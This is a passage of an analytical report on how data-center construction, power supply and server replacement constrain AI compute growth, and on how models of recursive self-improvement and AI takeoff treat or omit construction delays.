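*new compute per watt ÷ old compute per watt > 1 + (yearly cost of new servers ÷ yearly cost of a new building and its operation)*

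By Epoch AI's figures, the servers for one gigawatt cost $6.0 billion a year, and the building and its operation cost $2.6 billion. The new chips would have to provide at least 3.3 times as much compute per watt, which takes a little over three years if compute per watt grows 43 percent a year. Faster progress in chip design would shorten that time, and more expensive servers would lengthen it.

If no new site is available, replacing the servers at an existing one could pay after only about a year. A gigawatt of H100s at Colossus 1's density is about 720,000 GPUs, which would earn about $15 billion a year at $2.40 per GPU-hour if customers rented all of them all the time. Chips with 40 percent more compute per watt would earn another $6 billion a year, enough to cover the yearly cost of the new servers. If the new servers also lasted only three years, they would cost about $10 billion a year,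 and the operator would need to wait about a year and a half. Lower rents or idle GPUs would make the wait longer.

A severe shortage of sites therefore makes it more attractive to retire servers early. The old servers may still have some value elsewhere, for example in a country with plenty of power but few chips.

Replacing servers sooner gives a site a one-time increase in compute. Suppose a site replaces an equal share of its servers each year, and new chips improve by 43 percent a year. If servers last three years instead of five, the site has about 32 percent more compute on average because its chips are newer, but its yearly cost rises by about 39 percent at a discount rate of 9 percent. After that, the site's compute grows at the same 43 percent a year as before.

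Replacing old servers also adds little to total compute while the industry is growing fast. To keep up with chip supply, the industry would have to open almost 80 percent more IT power each year than the year before. At that rate, the servers installed five years ago take up about 5 percent as much power as this year's new sites, and those installed three years ago take up about 18 percent. If construction stopped growing, replacement would soon account for a much larger share of installations.

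A well-documented case of an operator replacing AI servers early at a large site is hard to find. The closest example may be in Denton, Texas, where Core Scientific has been converting a bitcoin mine into an AI data center for CoreWeave. Bitcoin mines already have large power connections, but their simple buildings usually lack the cooling and backup power that AI servers need. Epoch AI first lists the AI site in December 2024, with no capacity. It puts the site's IT power at 8 MW by the end of May 2025, 67 MW by the end of that year and 131 MW in late February 2026.

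The conversion took 14 months to reach 131 MW. The first building at Abilene, with about 103 MW, took 16 months from cleared land. The conversion reused an existing power connection, but the work on site was not much faster than new construction.

### Rack power, liquid cooling and higher voltages

An old hall may have enough total power for new servers but be unable to deliver enough of it to each rack. For example, a hall with 10 MW of IT power might hold 1,000 racks at 10 kW each. About 67 NVIDIA GB200 racks, at 150 kW each, would use all of that power and leave most of the floor empty. The cables, circuit breakers and cooling for each new rack would have to handle 15 times as much power as before.

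Switching to liquid cooling requires pipes, pumps and heat exchangers, and often new outdoor cooling equipment. Turner & Townsend's averages give a rough upper limit on the cost. Mechanical systems account for 33 percent of the cost of a liquid-cooled building, or about $4.4 billion of the $13.3 billion per gigawatt. An operator that replaced all of the cooling would still save up to two-thirds of the cost of a new building, before paying for changes to the electrical system. Compared with a new building, the extra $4.4 billion would raise the required improvement in compute per watt from 3.3-fold to about 4.2-fold, or four years of progress at the current pace.

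The operator also loses compute during the work. While xAI replaced the chillers at Colossus 1, the site lost 67,000 H100-equivalents, worth almost $4 million a day at $2.40 an hour each.

Voltage is the next obstacle. NVIDIA's current racks carry direct current internally at about 54 volts. At that voltage, a 150-kilowatt rack needs about 2,800 amperes and a 600-kilowatt rack would need about 11,000, which would take a very heavy copper conductor. In 2025, NVIDIA announced racks of about 600 kilowatts and a system to supply racks with 800-volt direct current, both planned for 2027. At 800 volts, a 600-kilowatt rack needs only 750 amperes. Song and colleagues also list higher-voltage direct current among the main trends in data center design.

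Most existing halls supply alternating current, so they would need converters, new protective equipment and different cables. The substation and grid connection could stay, so the refit would be much less work than building a new campus. An operator could also avoid the refit by choosing newer chips in lower-power racks, even if they were less efficient.

### Which design gains need new construction

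The need for construction depends less on how engineers designed a chip than on its racks and on what happens to the old servers:

| Change | Construction needed |
|---|---|
| More compute per chip at the same power, in a similar rack | None, if the new servers replace old ones |
| Less memory needed for the same work | None; it eases a shortage at the factory |
| More compute per watt, but in racks with much higher power | New cooling and power distribution in the hall, with the same grid connection |
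| New servers running alongside the old ones | Powered space for all the new servers, usually in a new building |
| The same chip, designed sooner | The same powered space as before, possibly needed earlier |

Design automation could therefore raise compute without new construction, but more slowly than the industry has so far. If it doubled the pace of efficiency gains, compute per watt would double about every 12 months instead of every 23. If power also kept doubling every 10 months, the compute record would double about every 5.4 months instead of every 7. If power stopped growing and operators replaced their servers regularly, compute would double only about once a year.

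## How models of recursive self-improvement treat construction

None of the main models of how fast AI could improve itself appears to include a separate delay for data-center construction. Some assume that money can buy compute almost immediately. Others take the supply of compute as given, or count only the time needed to train models and make chips.

How much construction matters in a model depends on the feedback loop. For the software loop, leaving construction out is reasonable over a period of months. A model of the chip-design loop can often leave out the construction delay, but it should include the limited amount of new power capacity that becomes available each year. A model of the chip-production loop that leaves out power plants and data centers overstates how fast running compute can grow.

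### Models in which money buys compute

In 2023, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, published one of the first formal models of very fast AI progress. In this model, an AI system's abilities depend on the *effective compute* used to train it, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the model, explains that better AI automates more tasks, which attracts more investment and speeds up hardware research. Both provide more compute for the next AI.

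*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes a model with one equation for the production of goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each combines capital, labor and effective compute, and the results determine how much capital and compute the economy has in the next time step. Capital is a single quantity, with no separate entry for data centers or power plants. In the median simulation, AI that could do all cognitive work arrives in 2045, and going from AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do 100 percent takes 3.6 years.

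The model contains one hardware delay, set to a year by default. It covers the time before an improved chip comes into use, averaged over improvements that need a new chip factory and those that don't. The model doesn't separately represent the time to build a data center for the chips, although a new chip still takes months or years to make up a large share of the world's computing power.

One year is short for what this delay has to cover. TSMC's best time from a final design to volume production is three quarters, and most of the output of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip will take about two years. Neither case involves building a new factory. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can change the parameters, including this delay. A longer delay makes software more important relative to hardware.

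Epoch AI also has its own model, GATE, which links AI progress to investment and economic output. In their article on lead times, Edelman and Ho note that models like GATE "do not very explicitly model serial time bottlenecks", such as the years needed to build a data center or a chip factory. They add that these bottlenecks should moderate the economic effects GATE predicts.

In GATE, the optimal policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. Epoch AI calls this prediction dubious, mainly because nobody knows what such an investment would earn. Even if investors committed the money immediately, the compute would take decades to build at anything like current rates. If all the money went to data centers at $38 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for about 660 GW of IT power. Wiring that capacity would take 2 million to 4 million electrician-years, at 3,000 to 6,000 per gigawatt, and the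 United States has about 821,000 electricians.

### Models that take compute as given

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has a model that automates the work of AI researchers in stages, starting with coding. The model uses a forecast of future compute as an input, so construction delays can affect its results only through that forecast. If the forecast allows for realistic build times, the model leaves out little at first. The omission matters later if AI progress changes how much companies spend on data centers or how fast they can build them, because the forecast stays fixed.

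In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) hold compute fixed in their main model. They ask whether AI progress could speed up by itself, without more researchers or chips, which they call a *self-sustaining acceleration*.

Their model has two feedback loops. In the first, better algorithms directly affect how hard it is to find the next improvement. In the second, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and those systems then help to find further improvements. The strength of each link is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and progress accelerates if the loops add up to more than one:

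*direct effect of algorithms on research + (effect of algorithms on capabilities × effect of capabilities on research) > 1*

If the direct effect is 0.4 and the route through capabilities contributes 0.5, a 10 percent improvement in algorithms raises new progress by about 9 percent, so growth continues but slows in percentage terms. If the route through capabilities contributes 0.7 instead, the same improvement raises new progress by about 11 percent, and growth speeds up.

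To test the condition against data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors:

*return to research × research effort gained per capability point × capability points gained from better algorithms > 1*

The return to research is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in the staff and compute that went into it. Efficiency and these inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The third factor is about 6.5, so a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the score by about 0.065 points.

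The middle factor then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so moving from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise the company's research productivity by about 15 percent.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was little evidence that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude, which works out to 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is rising.

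The result of this comparison depends on which estimates are used. Cunningham and colleagues also list two estimates of algorithmic progress that cover more than the first stage of training, one of 3.5-fold a year and one of tenfold. If nothing else changes, the first would lower the threshold only to about 13 percent. The second would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. However, technical workers surveyed by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point, well below the lowest of these thresholds.

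The return to research in this calculation comes from years in which AI companies also tripled their experimental compute each year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that extra AI labor raises research effort the same way extra staff and chips did in those years. If AI labor became abundant while the number of chips stayed the same, each additional capability point would probably add less to research effort.

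A larger version of the model lets compute grow. More capable AI raises economic output, or a single company's revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues assume that spending on compute rises one-for-one with output and that the compute is available immediately, without waiting for a building or a grid connection. For a single company, they also assume that its purchases don't substantially change prices. That assumption is a poor description of 2026, when memory prices rose by more than 60 percent in a quarter. They have not yet calibrated this version, partly because they expect the economic loops to be slower.

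They discuss power and construction only when considering what could prevent an acceleration. They note that power, capital or slower economic growth could constrain compute, and cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Canceled projects were worth $85 billion over three years. That is about an eighth of what four technology companies plan to spend in 2026 alone, so cancellations have so far been a much smaller obstacle than shortages of power and equipment.

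### Delays around the loop

Forethought pays more attention to delays than the other groups do. Its 2025 essay gives each loop a typical lag:

| Loop | Lags listed by Forethought |
|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new leading model; less for later refinements |
| Chip design | Months to bring new technology into chip factories; many months to print a stock of chips |
| Chip production | Years to build new chip factories |

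The main text does not list a lag for data centers or power. The essay mentions construction and energy production elsewhere, among the industries whose owners would gain influence if all three loops were running. Forethought also estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold before it ran out of energy that can be captured on Earth. This estimate limits the eventual size of the loop but does not cover how long each step takes.

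Forethought answers the objection that its list is incomplete by arguing that a loop need not move at the pace of its slowest part, because AI would automate the fastest parts first and the resulting progress would shorten the slower ones. This argument works for parts that can proceed separately. For example, engineers can design several better chips for existing factories before ASML finishes a better lithography machine. It works less well for a powered site, because even an advanced chip can't run without one.

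Leaving a delay out of a model affects the predicted speed of a loop more than whether the loop accelerates. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by Forethought, calls the time needed for one trip around a loop its *generation time*. Many models use equations in which every improvement feeds back immediately. If the feedback is strong enough, such an equation predicts infinite capability by a definite date. Modelers can use the equation without believing in the infinity, but it still predicts enormous gains in very little time just before that date.

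A simple example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows where those gains come from. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The same researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The waits add up to four years:

*2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4*

An unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years only because each one takes half as long as the one before. If every cycle of self-improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number fit into any period, and capability stays finite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this holds no matter how large each improvement is.

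Growth can still be extremely fast when trips have a minimum length. If each trip multiplies capability by the same factor, growth speeds up while the trips get shorter, then becomes exponential at a steady rate once they reach the minimum. If the factor keeps rising, growth keeps accelerating even when every trip takes the same time.

Forethought estimates about a 75 percent chance that software and chip design together would produce accelerating progress, and about 90 percent for all three loops together, if regulation and conflict don't interfere. Those estimates depend on how much output each doubling of research or robots produces. A fixed construction delay would not change that ratio, so it gives little reason to lower the percentages. But it would limit how quickly the loops could run, and these scenarios are so dramatic because their doubling times are very short.

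### Why the software loop can leave construction out

The strongest reason to ignore construction is that operators can use better software on chips that are already running, as soon as the code is ready. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

AI companies can also shift compute they already have into the self-improvement loop without waiting for new data centers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that ran AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which is faster than any company can expand its data centers. Similarly, Epoch AI expected in 2025 that the compute used for the largest training runs would keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two even if total compute grew more slowly,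 because companies could give training a larger share.

Reallocating existing chips to research is a one-time gain, but it could be a large one. A company that uses a third of its chips for research can triple its research compute by shutting down everything else. With enough money, it could also outbid other companies for chips that are already running, and expand its compute several times over before it needed new buildings.

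Long construction times make it safer to take compute as given over short periods. The sites that will open in the next year are already under construction, and a sudden breakthrough in AI research could add few others. If a software loop lasted six months, it would end before a data center started in response could open. Modeling those six months requires a good estimate of the chips in operation but not a theory of construction.

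That defense is weaker over longer periods. Over three years, most of the compute in use could come from sites that opened after the loop began. A model then needs to include an estimate of how much power those sites have, or at least use a compute forecast based on one.

### Experiments need compute

The main reply to the software argument is that AI research needs chips as well as ideas, because researchers have to test new training methods by training models. Even a million AI researchers would make little progress if they all had to wait for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs of its products.

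Economists describe this kind of problem with a *constant-elasticity production function*, which shows how much output two inputs produce together. For AI research, the inputs are compute for experiments and labor, human or artificial:

*research effort = (a × compute^ρ + (1 − a) × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

The weight *a* sets how much compute matters relative to labor, and *ρ* (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. If *ρ* is above zero, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute, but if it is below zero, each input limits what the other can achieve. Economists often express the same property as the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which equals 1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*), so *ρ* = 0 corresponds to σ = 1.

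For a worked case, give the two inputs equal weights, set *ρ* at −0.2 and start with one unit of each. Research effort is then also 1. As labor grows, labor^−0.2 shrinks toward zero and only the compute term remains:

*maximum research effort = 0.5^(1 ÷ −0.2) = 0.5^−5 = 32*

Unlimited labor on fixed compute would make research at most 32 times as fast. Most of the gain takes an enormous amount of labor:

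| Labor, compared with today | Research effort, with compute fixed |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.8 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times |
| 1,000 times | 10.4 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 23.6 times |
| Unlimited | 32 times |

With a 32-fold speed-up, a year would contain as much research effort as 32 years at today's rate. Progress would speed up by less, because many researchers working at once duplicate some of each other's work and good ideas get harder to find. Even so, a compute bottleneck of this strength wouldn't prevent a dramatic burst of progress.

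The limit on research effort rises in proportion to compute. With twice as many chips for experiments, it is 64 times the original effort, and with ten times as many it is 320 times. Once AI labor is abundant, research effort can therefore grow further only through more compute in operation or more efficient experiments. Although no single improvement needs a new building, the software loop then begins to depend on construction.

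The maximum is very sensitive to *ρ*, which nobody has measured well. With equal weights, it is 2 times at *ρ* = −1, 4 times at −0.5 and about 1,000 times at −0.1. At *ρ* = −0.2, raising compute's weight from 50 to 70 percent lowers the maximum from 32 times to 6, and reducing the weight to 30 percent raises the maximum to about 400.

### Two conflicting estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labor can replace compute. They collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek.

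The method estimates the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from how companies responded to a change in relative prices. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers over those years. If the two inputs can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by buying a lot more compute per researcher, whereas the ratio should hardly have changed if the inputs have to be used in fixed proportions.

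In the first version, the input is the amount of research compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 2.58, which implies that when compute becomes half as expensive relative to a researcher, a company uses about six times as much of it per researcher. On this estimate, labor can readily replace compute, so software self-improvement need not stall for lack of chips.

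The second version counts experiments. A test of a new training method may be convincing only if researchers run it on a model nearly as large as the best current ones, and those models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore use:

*near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute*

Here *x* accounts for the use of small experiments to predict the results of large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from a test one-thousandth the size of the largest training run, *x* is 1,000. With this adjustment, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, adding more AI researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

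The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions. If the elasticity is above one, explosive growth is possible as long as new ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If it is below one, explosive growth requires each improvement to make the next so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would eventually produce it, a condition Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

There is a statistical reason to doubt the first estimate, 2.58. If the amount of compute were what mattered, taking the size of the largest models into account should not change the estimate, but it reduces it to about zero. The first estimate also falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. The 0.89 estimate is just below the dividing line of one, although its margin of error includes one.

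The second estimate rests on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments each year, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments suggests that research used about nine times as much compute as training. An error in the assumed ratio would affect the result only if it grew or shrank over time.

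Neither number is reliable enough to put into a forecast. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a better test, in which an AI company would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. They note that this would be expensive, and that a cheaper substitute would be to ask research managers how much they would gain from twice the staff or twice the chips.

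Better AI might also relax the limit by choosing experiments more carefully. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic assessment in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. If AI systems also became better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests, *x*, which Whitfill and Wu treat as constant, would rise and the same chips would support more useful experiments.

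### Algorithms that only work at large scale

Compute could also limit the software loop because some improvements may help only when a company has enough chips to train a very large model. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others which found that algorithmic efficiency had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Over five years, those rates compound to about 98-fold and 8-fold.

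If this pattern continued, past progress would be a poor guide to what a company could do with a fixed number of chips. Part of the gain came from algorithms suited to ever larger models, which a company with a constant supply of compute could not have used. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case in which capability stops growing once the algorithms require more training compute than is available.

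But they also give a good reason why progress on fixed compute might be faster than the historical figure for small runs suggests. Researchers may have found algorithms for large models because companies kept buying more chips and paid them to look for ways to use the chips. If chips became scarce, the same researchers, or AI systems, could look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

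A model of the software loop can reasonably leave out construction for the first months, and possibly for a year or more if AI labor can replace experiments. Leaving it out becomes an error if the model covers several years and assumes both that experiments are essential and that compute will keep growing at its recent pace. The results then depend on new data centers, and the model doesn't account for whether they can be built.

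### The chip-design loop

Construction can overlap with chip development, so a better chip can often go into a building that crews began two years earlier. In that case, construction adds no delay to the chip's deployment.

For this loop, Forethought's list of lags is therefore nearly complete. It leaves out the months for installation and testing, and any work to adapt cooling and cables to a new type of rack, but these delays are short compared with the many months needed to manufacture the chips.

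The amount of available power is a more serious omission. A chip design that doubles compute per watt doubles compute only at the sites that install it, and older sites keep their existing chips until it pays to replace them. A model that applies the improvement to all the world's compute at once overstates the gain. Davidson's model partly avoids this error because new chips take time to become a large share of the total, but it does not limit the number of chips to what the available power can run.

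The limit on construction could change these models' results considerably. About 70 percent of the growth in compute at the largest sites since 2024 came from more power, and about 30 percent from better chips. A model of the chip-design loop that starts from the recent growth of compute includes both, so if it assumes that AI engineers can speed up all of that growth, it also assumes that they can speed up data-center construction.

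Leaving construction out is fair in a model that tracks only compute per watt and forecasts power separately, but it is an error in one that converts better chip designs directly into total compute.

### The chip-production loop

Epoch AI estimates that a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build and a very large data center takes two to three. A developer could start the data center when the factory was half finished and still have it ready for the first chips. Adding a separate data-center delay to the "years" Forethought gives for new factories would therefore count the same time twice.

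Data-center builders have less slack when a manufacturer upgrades an existing chip factory, which takes about two years. The extra chips could then arrive as soon as a large new data center could open, or sooner. To be ready for them, builders would have to start the site at about the same time as the upgrade, based on a forecast of the chips' arrival.

But good timing does not fix a shortage of workers or equipment. Ten times as many chips would need ten times as much power if the power per chip stayed the same. Transformer factories, turbine factories and the electrician workforce would have to grow along with the chip factories. These industries draw on some of the same workers, so building chip factories faster could slow construction of the sites that the chips need.

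Forethought defines this loop as the automation of all the labor needed to build and run chip factories, including mining and transport. Robots that could do all that work could probably also build a data center, which is a simpler structure, and the shortage of electricians would then matter much less. Epoch AI thinks robots might speed up construction and AI might improve project designs, but it calls these possibilities very speculative.

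Robots that build chip factories would also have to spend part of their time building power plants and data centers. Forethought argues that twice as many robots can build twice as much. That remains true when there are more things to build, but each doubling would take more work. If chip factories took half of the robots' effort and power plants and data centers took the other half, a model that counted only the factories would make each doubling look twice as fast as it was.

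The omission matters more before automation reaches that level, because people would still wire the sites. A model that leaves out these workers could show chip production growing faster than anyone could connect the chips to power.

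## Adding a construction step to a model of the feedback loop

In a small model, if AI cut the time to design a chip from 24 months to 2, new compute would arrive 1.4 to 2.6 times sooner, depending mainly on whether the chips needed a new building. In a model of steady growth with a two-year construction delay, doubling the strength of the feedback raises the growth rate by only 41 percent. If the industry can open only a fixed amount of new capacity each year, the growth rate falls every year unless chips keep improving.

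All the inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration, although most are close to durations and rates observed so far.

### One cycle from design to running compute

Suppose a new chip takes 24 months to design and 9 months to manufacture, and its data center takes 24 months to build. Each generation of chips has to be running before AI can design the next one, so each cycle lasts from the start of design until the chips are running. Now suppose AI cuts design time from 24 months to 2.

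| Arrangement | Cycle before | Cycle after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step waits for the previous one | 24 + 9 + 24 = 57 months | 2 + 9 + 24 = 35 months | 1.6 times |
| Construction starts alongside design | The longer of 33 and 24 = 33 months | The longer of 11 and 24 = 24 months | 1.4 times |
| Chips go into an existing site after a 3-month refit | 24 + 9 + 3 = 36 months | 2 + 9 + 3 = 14 months | 2.6 times |

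The second row is the realistic case for a new site, because builders don't wait for a finished chip. In that row, AI cuts design time by 22 months, but the compute arrives only 9 months sooner. Once design takes 15 months or less, the building is the last thing to be ready, so speeding up design further doesn't make the compute arrive any sooner.

If each cycle doubled running compute, annual growth would rise from 29 to 41 percent in the second row and from 26 to 81 percent in the third. But a refit adds no power, so to reach 81 percent, engineers would have to double compute per watt every 14 months, compared with about every 23 months at the recent pace.

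The example exaggerates the wait between generations, since chip companies design several at once.

### Growth with a delay

A cycle treats progress as a series of jumps. An equation can treat it as continuous growth:

*dC/dt = g × C(t − D)*

*C* is running compute and *dC/dt* is the amount added per year. *D* is the delay in years, and *C(t − D)* is the compute that was running when builders committed to the sites opening now. The feedback strength *g* is the amount of new compute that each unit of running compute leads to in a year, through the revenue it earns or the chips it helps to design.

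To find the steady growth rate *r*, substitute *C = e^(rt)*. The left side becomes *r × e^(rt)* and the right side becomes *g × e^(rt) × e^(−rD)*. Dividing both by *e^(rt)* gives:

*r = g × e^(−rD)*

The growth rate appears on both sides, so a computer has to find it numerically:

| Delay | Growth rate with g = 1 | Compute after a year | Growth rate with g = 2 | Gain from doubling g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
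| None | 1.00 | 2.7 times | 2.00 | 100% |
| One year | 0.57 | 1.8 times | 0.85 | 50% |
| Two years | 0.43 | 1.5 times | 0.60 | 41% |

A one-year delay corresponds to 9 months of manufacture and a 3-month refit, and a two-year delay to a new building. A delay slows growth because today's additions depend on the smaller stock of compute that existed one or two years ago. With *g* = 1 and a two-year delay, the compute running two years ago was 43 percent of today's, so the industry adds compute at a rate of 43 percent of today's stock per year.

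Doubling *g* makes the stock grow faster, but this also makes the two-year-old stock smaller relative to today's, which cancels much of the gain. With a two-year delay, *g* would have to rise 4.7-fold to double the growth rate. Cutting the delay from two years to one would raise the growth rate by 33 percent, almost as much as doubling *g*. Better chip design mainly raises *g*, while faster construction shortens *D*.

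Economists have used this kind of equation for decades to study *time-to-build*, the wait before an investment becomes productive. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (Fabbri, Faggian and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for the highest growth rate an economy can reach when all its capital takes a fixed time to install. It cites company data showing that new facilities took about two years on average, so data centers are not unusually slow to build by other industries' standards.

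A delay can also be spread out. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, add one to a model of an economy in which AI can do most human work. In their version, investment adjusts gradually toward its new level, with some of the effect arriving at once and some much later. In the notation above, with an average delay of *1 ÷ η* years, the growth rate is:

*r = (η ÷ 2) × (√(1 + 4g ÷ η) − 1)*

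With *g* = 1, this gives a growth rate of 0.62 for an average delay of one year and 0.50 for two, slightly faster than with a fixed delay. A fixed delay suits a single building, which provides no compute until it opens. A spread-out delay is closer to a campus that opens in phases, although no new campus provides compute on the first day of construction.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that they can ignore a reduction to about 60 percent of the original growth rate, because other parts of their model are more uncertain. That is reasonable for their question, which is whether AI could make the economy grow by more than 30 percent a year, but less reasonable for predicting the effect of better chip design. This is because the delay reduces the growth rate by a larger fraction as the feedback gets stronger. With *g* = 10 and an average delay of one year, their formula gives a growth rate of 2.7,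 only 27 percent of the rate without a delay.

The delay may also lengthen as projects get larger. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI expect it to grow by a year for each tenfold increase in compute. If the delay starts at two years, this would lower the growth rate from 0.43 to 0.35. They also consider an increase of four months per tenfold plausible, which would lower the rate to 0.40 instead.

### A limit on how much can open each year

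The delay equation puts no limit on the build rate, although the supply of electricians and transformers does.

Suppose the world has 30 GW of AI data centers and can add 20 GW a year. All the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling and other overheads, according to Epoch AI. Adding 20 GW a year is slightly less than recent growth would require. The world's AI compute is growing 2.5-fold a year on one estimate and 3.3-fold on another, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. If compute per watt improves by 43 percent a year, builders would have to add between 22 and 39 GW in the first year to sustain that growth.

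| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at the end of the year | 50 GW | 70 GW | 90 GW |
| Growth in power | 67% | 40% | 29% |
| Growth in compute if new chips improve 43% a year | 95% | 70% | 59% |
| Growth in compute if compute per watt improves at twice that pace | 136% | 118% | 111% |

The last two rows assume that old servers keep running and that only the new sites get the better chips.

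If chips don't improve, compute grows only as fast as power, and its growth rate falls toward zero. If they do, compute growth slows toward the rate of chip improvement, which is 43 percent a year in one case and 104 percent in the other. After three years, the world has 5.3 times its starting compute in the first case and 10.9 times in the second.

Automated chip design can therefore make a large difference even when the build rate is fixed. But the gain depends on finding better chips every year, since a single better design would speed up growth only for a while.

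### If AI also raises the build rate

AI might help builders finish more capacity each year, for instance through robots or better project planning. The effect depends on whether the build rate rises once or keeps rising:

| Capacity added in each of three years | Power after three years | Growth in power each year |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 and 20 GW | 90 GW | 67%, 40%, 29% |
| 40, 40 and 40 GW | 150 GW | 133%, 57%, 36% |
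| 20, 20 and 40 GW | 110 GW | 67%, 40%, 57% |
| 20, 30 and 45 GW | 125 GW | 67%, 60%, 56% |

Doubling the build rate once adds a lot of power, but growth slows again from the second year. If the doubling comes two years late because factories and training courses take time to expand, the extra power added over the three years falls by two-thirds.

Growth stays fast only if the build rate itself keeps growing. In the last row, the build rate rises by 50 percent a year, and growth in power approaches the same rate. With chips also improving by 43 percent a year, compute grows by 95, 105 and 110 percent in successive years. AI would then be speeding up two parts of the loop at once, and their effects multiply.

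### A forecast of AI abilities under slower compute growth

Slower growth in compute matters mainly because it could slow the growth of AI's abilities. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate by how much in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure ability with METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months.

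Their model has two parts. In the first, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In the second, researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute:

*yearly improvement in algorithms ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ*

*A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *E* is the compute for experiments. The larger *β* is, the faster new ideas get harder to find, while a larger *λ* means extra experiments help more. In the long run, *A* grows *λ ÷ β* times as fast as *E*. More compute therefore raises the time horizon in two ways, through larger training runs and better algorithms.

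Both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues show that, in their model, this makes growth in one proportional to growth in the other:

*future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)*

If compute grows at half its old rate, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family use the same algorithms, so differences between them come mostly from compute. The model predicts that, on logarithmic scales, the time horizon rises with compute along the same straight line in both families. One slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95 percent after adjusting for how efficiently developers had used the training compute. The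 check covers only two families, and the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models.

For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported by The Information. Compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. They compare the results with a continuation of the old trend:

| Milestone | Delay caused by slower compute growth |
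|---|---|
| One-week tasks, completed half the time | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, completed half the time | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, completed 80% of the time | 7 years |

More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 on the old trend comes a year late, and one due in 2033 comes five years late. The delays are longer still if extra compute has diminishing returns, as the leveling off suggests. One-week tasks then come seven years late instead of two.

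The forecast has no construction step. It converts dollars into compute in the year OpenAI spends them and assumes that new compute improves AI systems immediately. If OpenAI's projections already allow for build times, adding a separate construction delay would count them twice. Otherwise, late construction would push the milestones back further.

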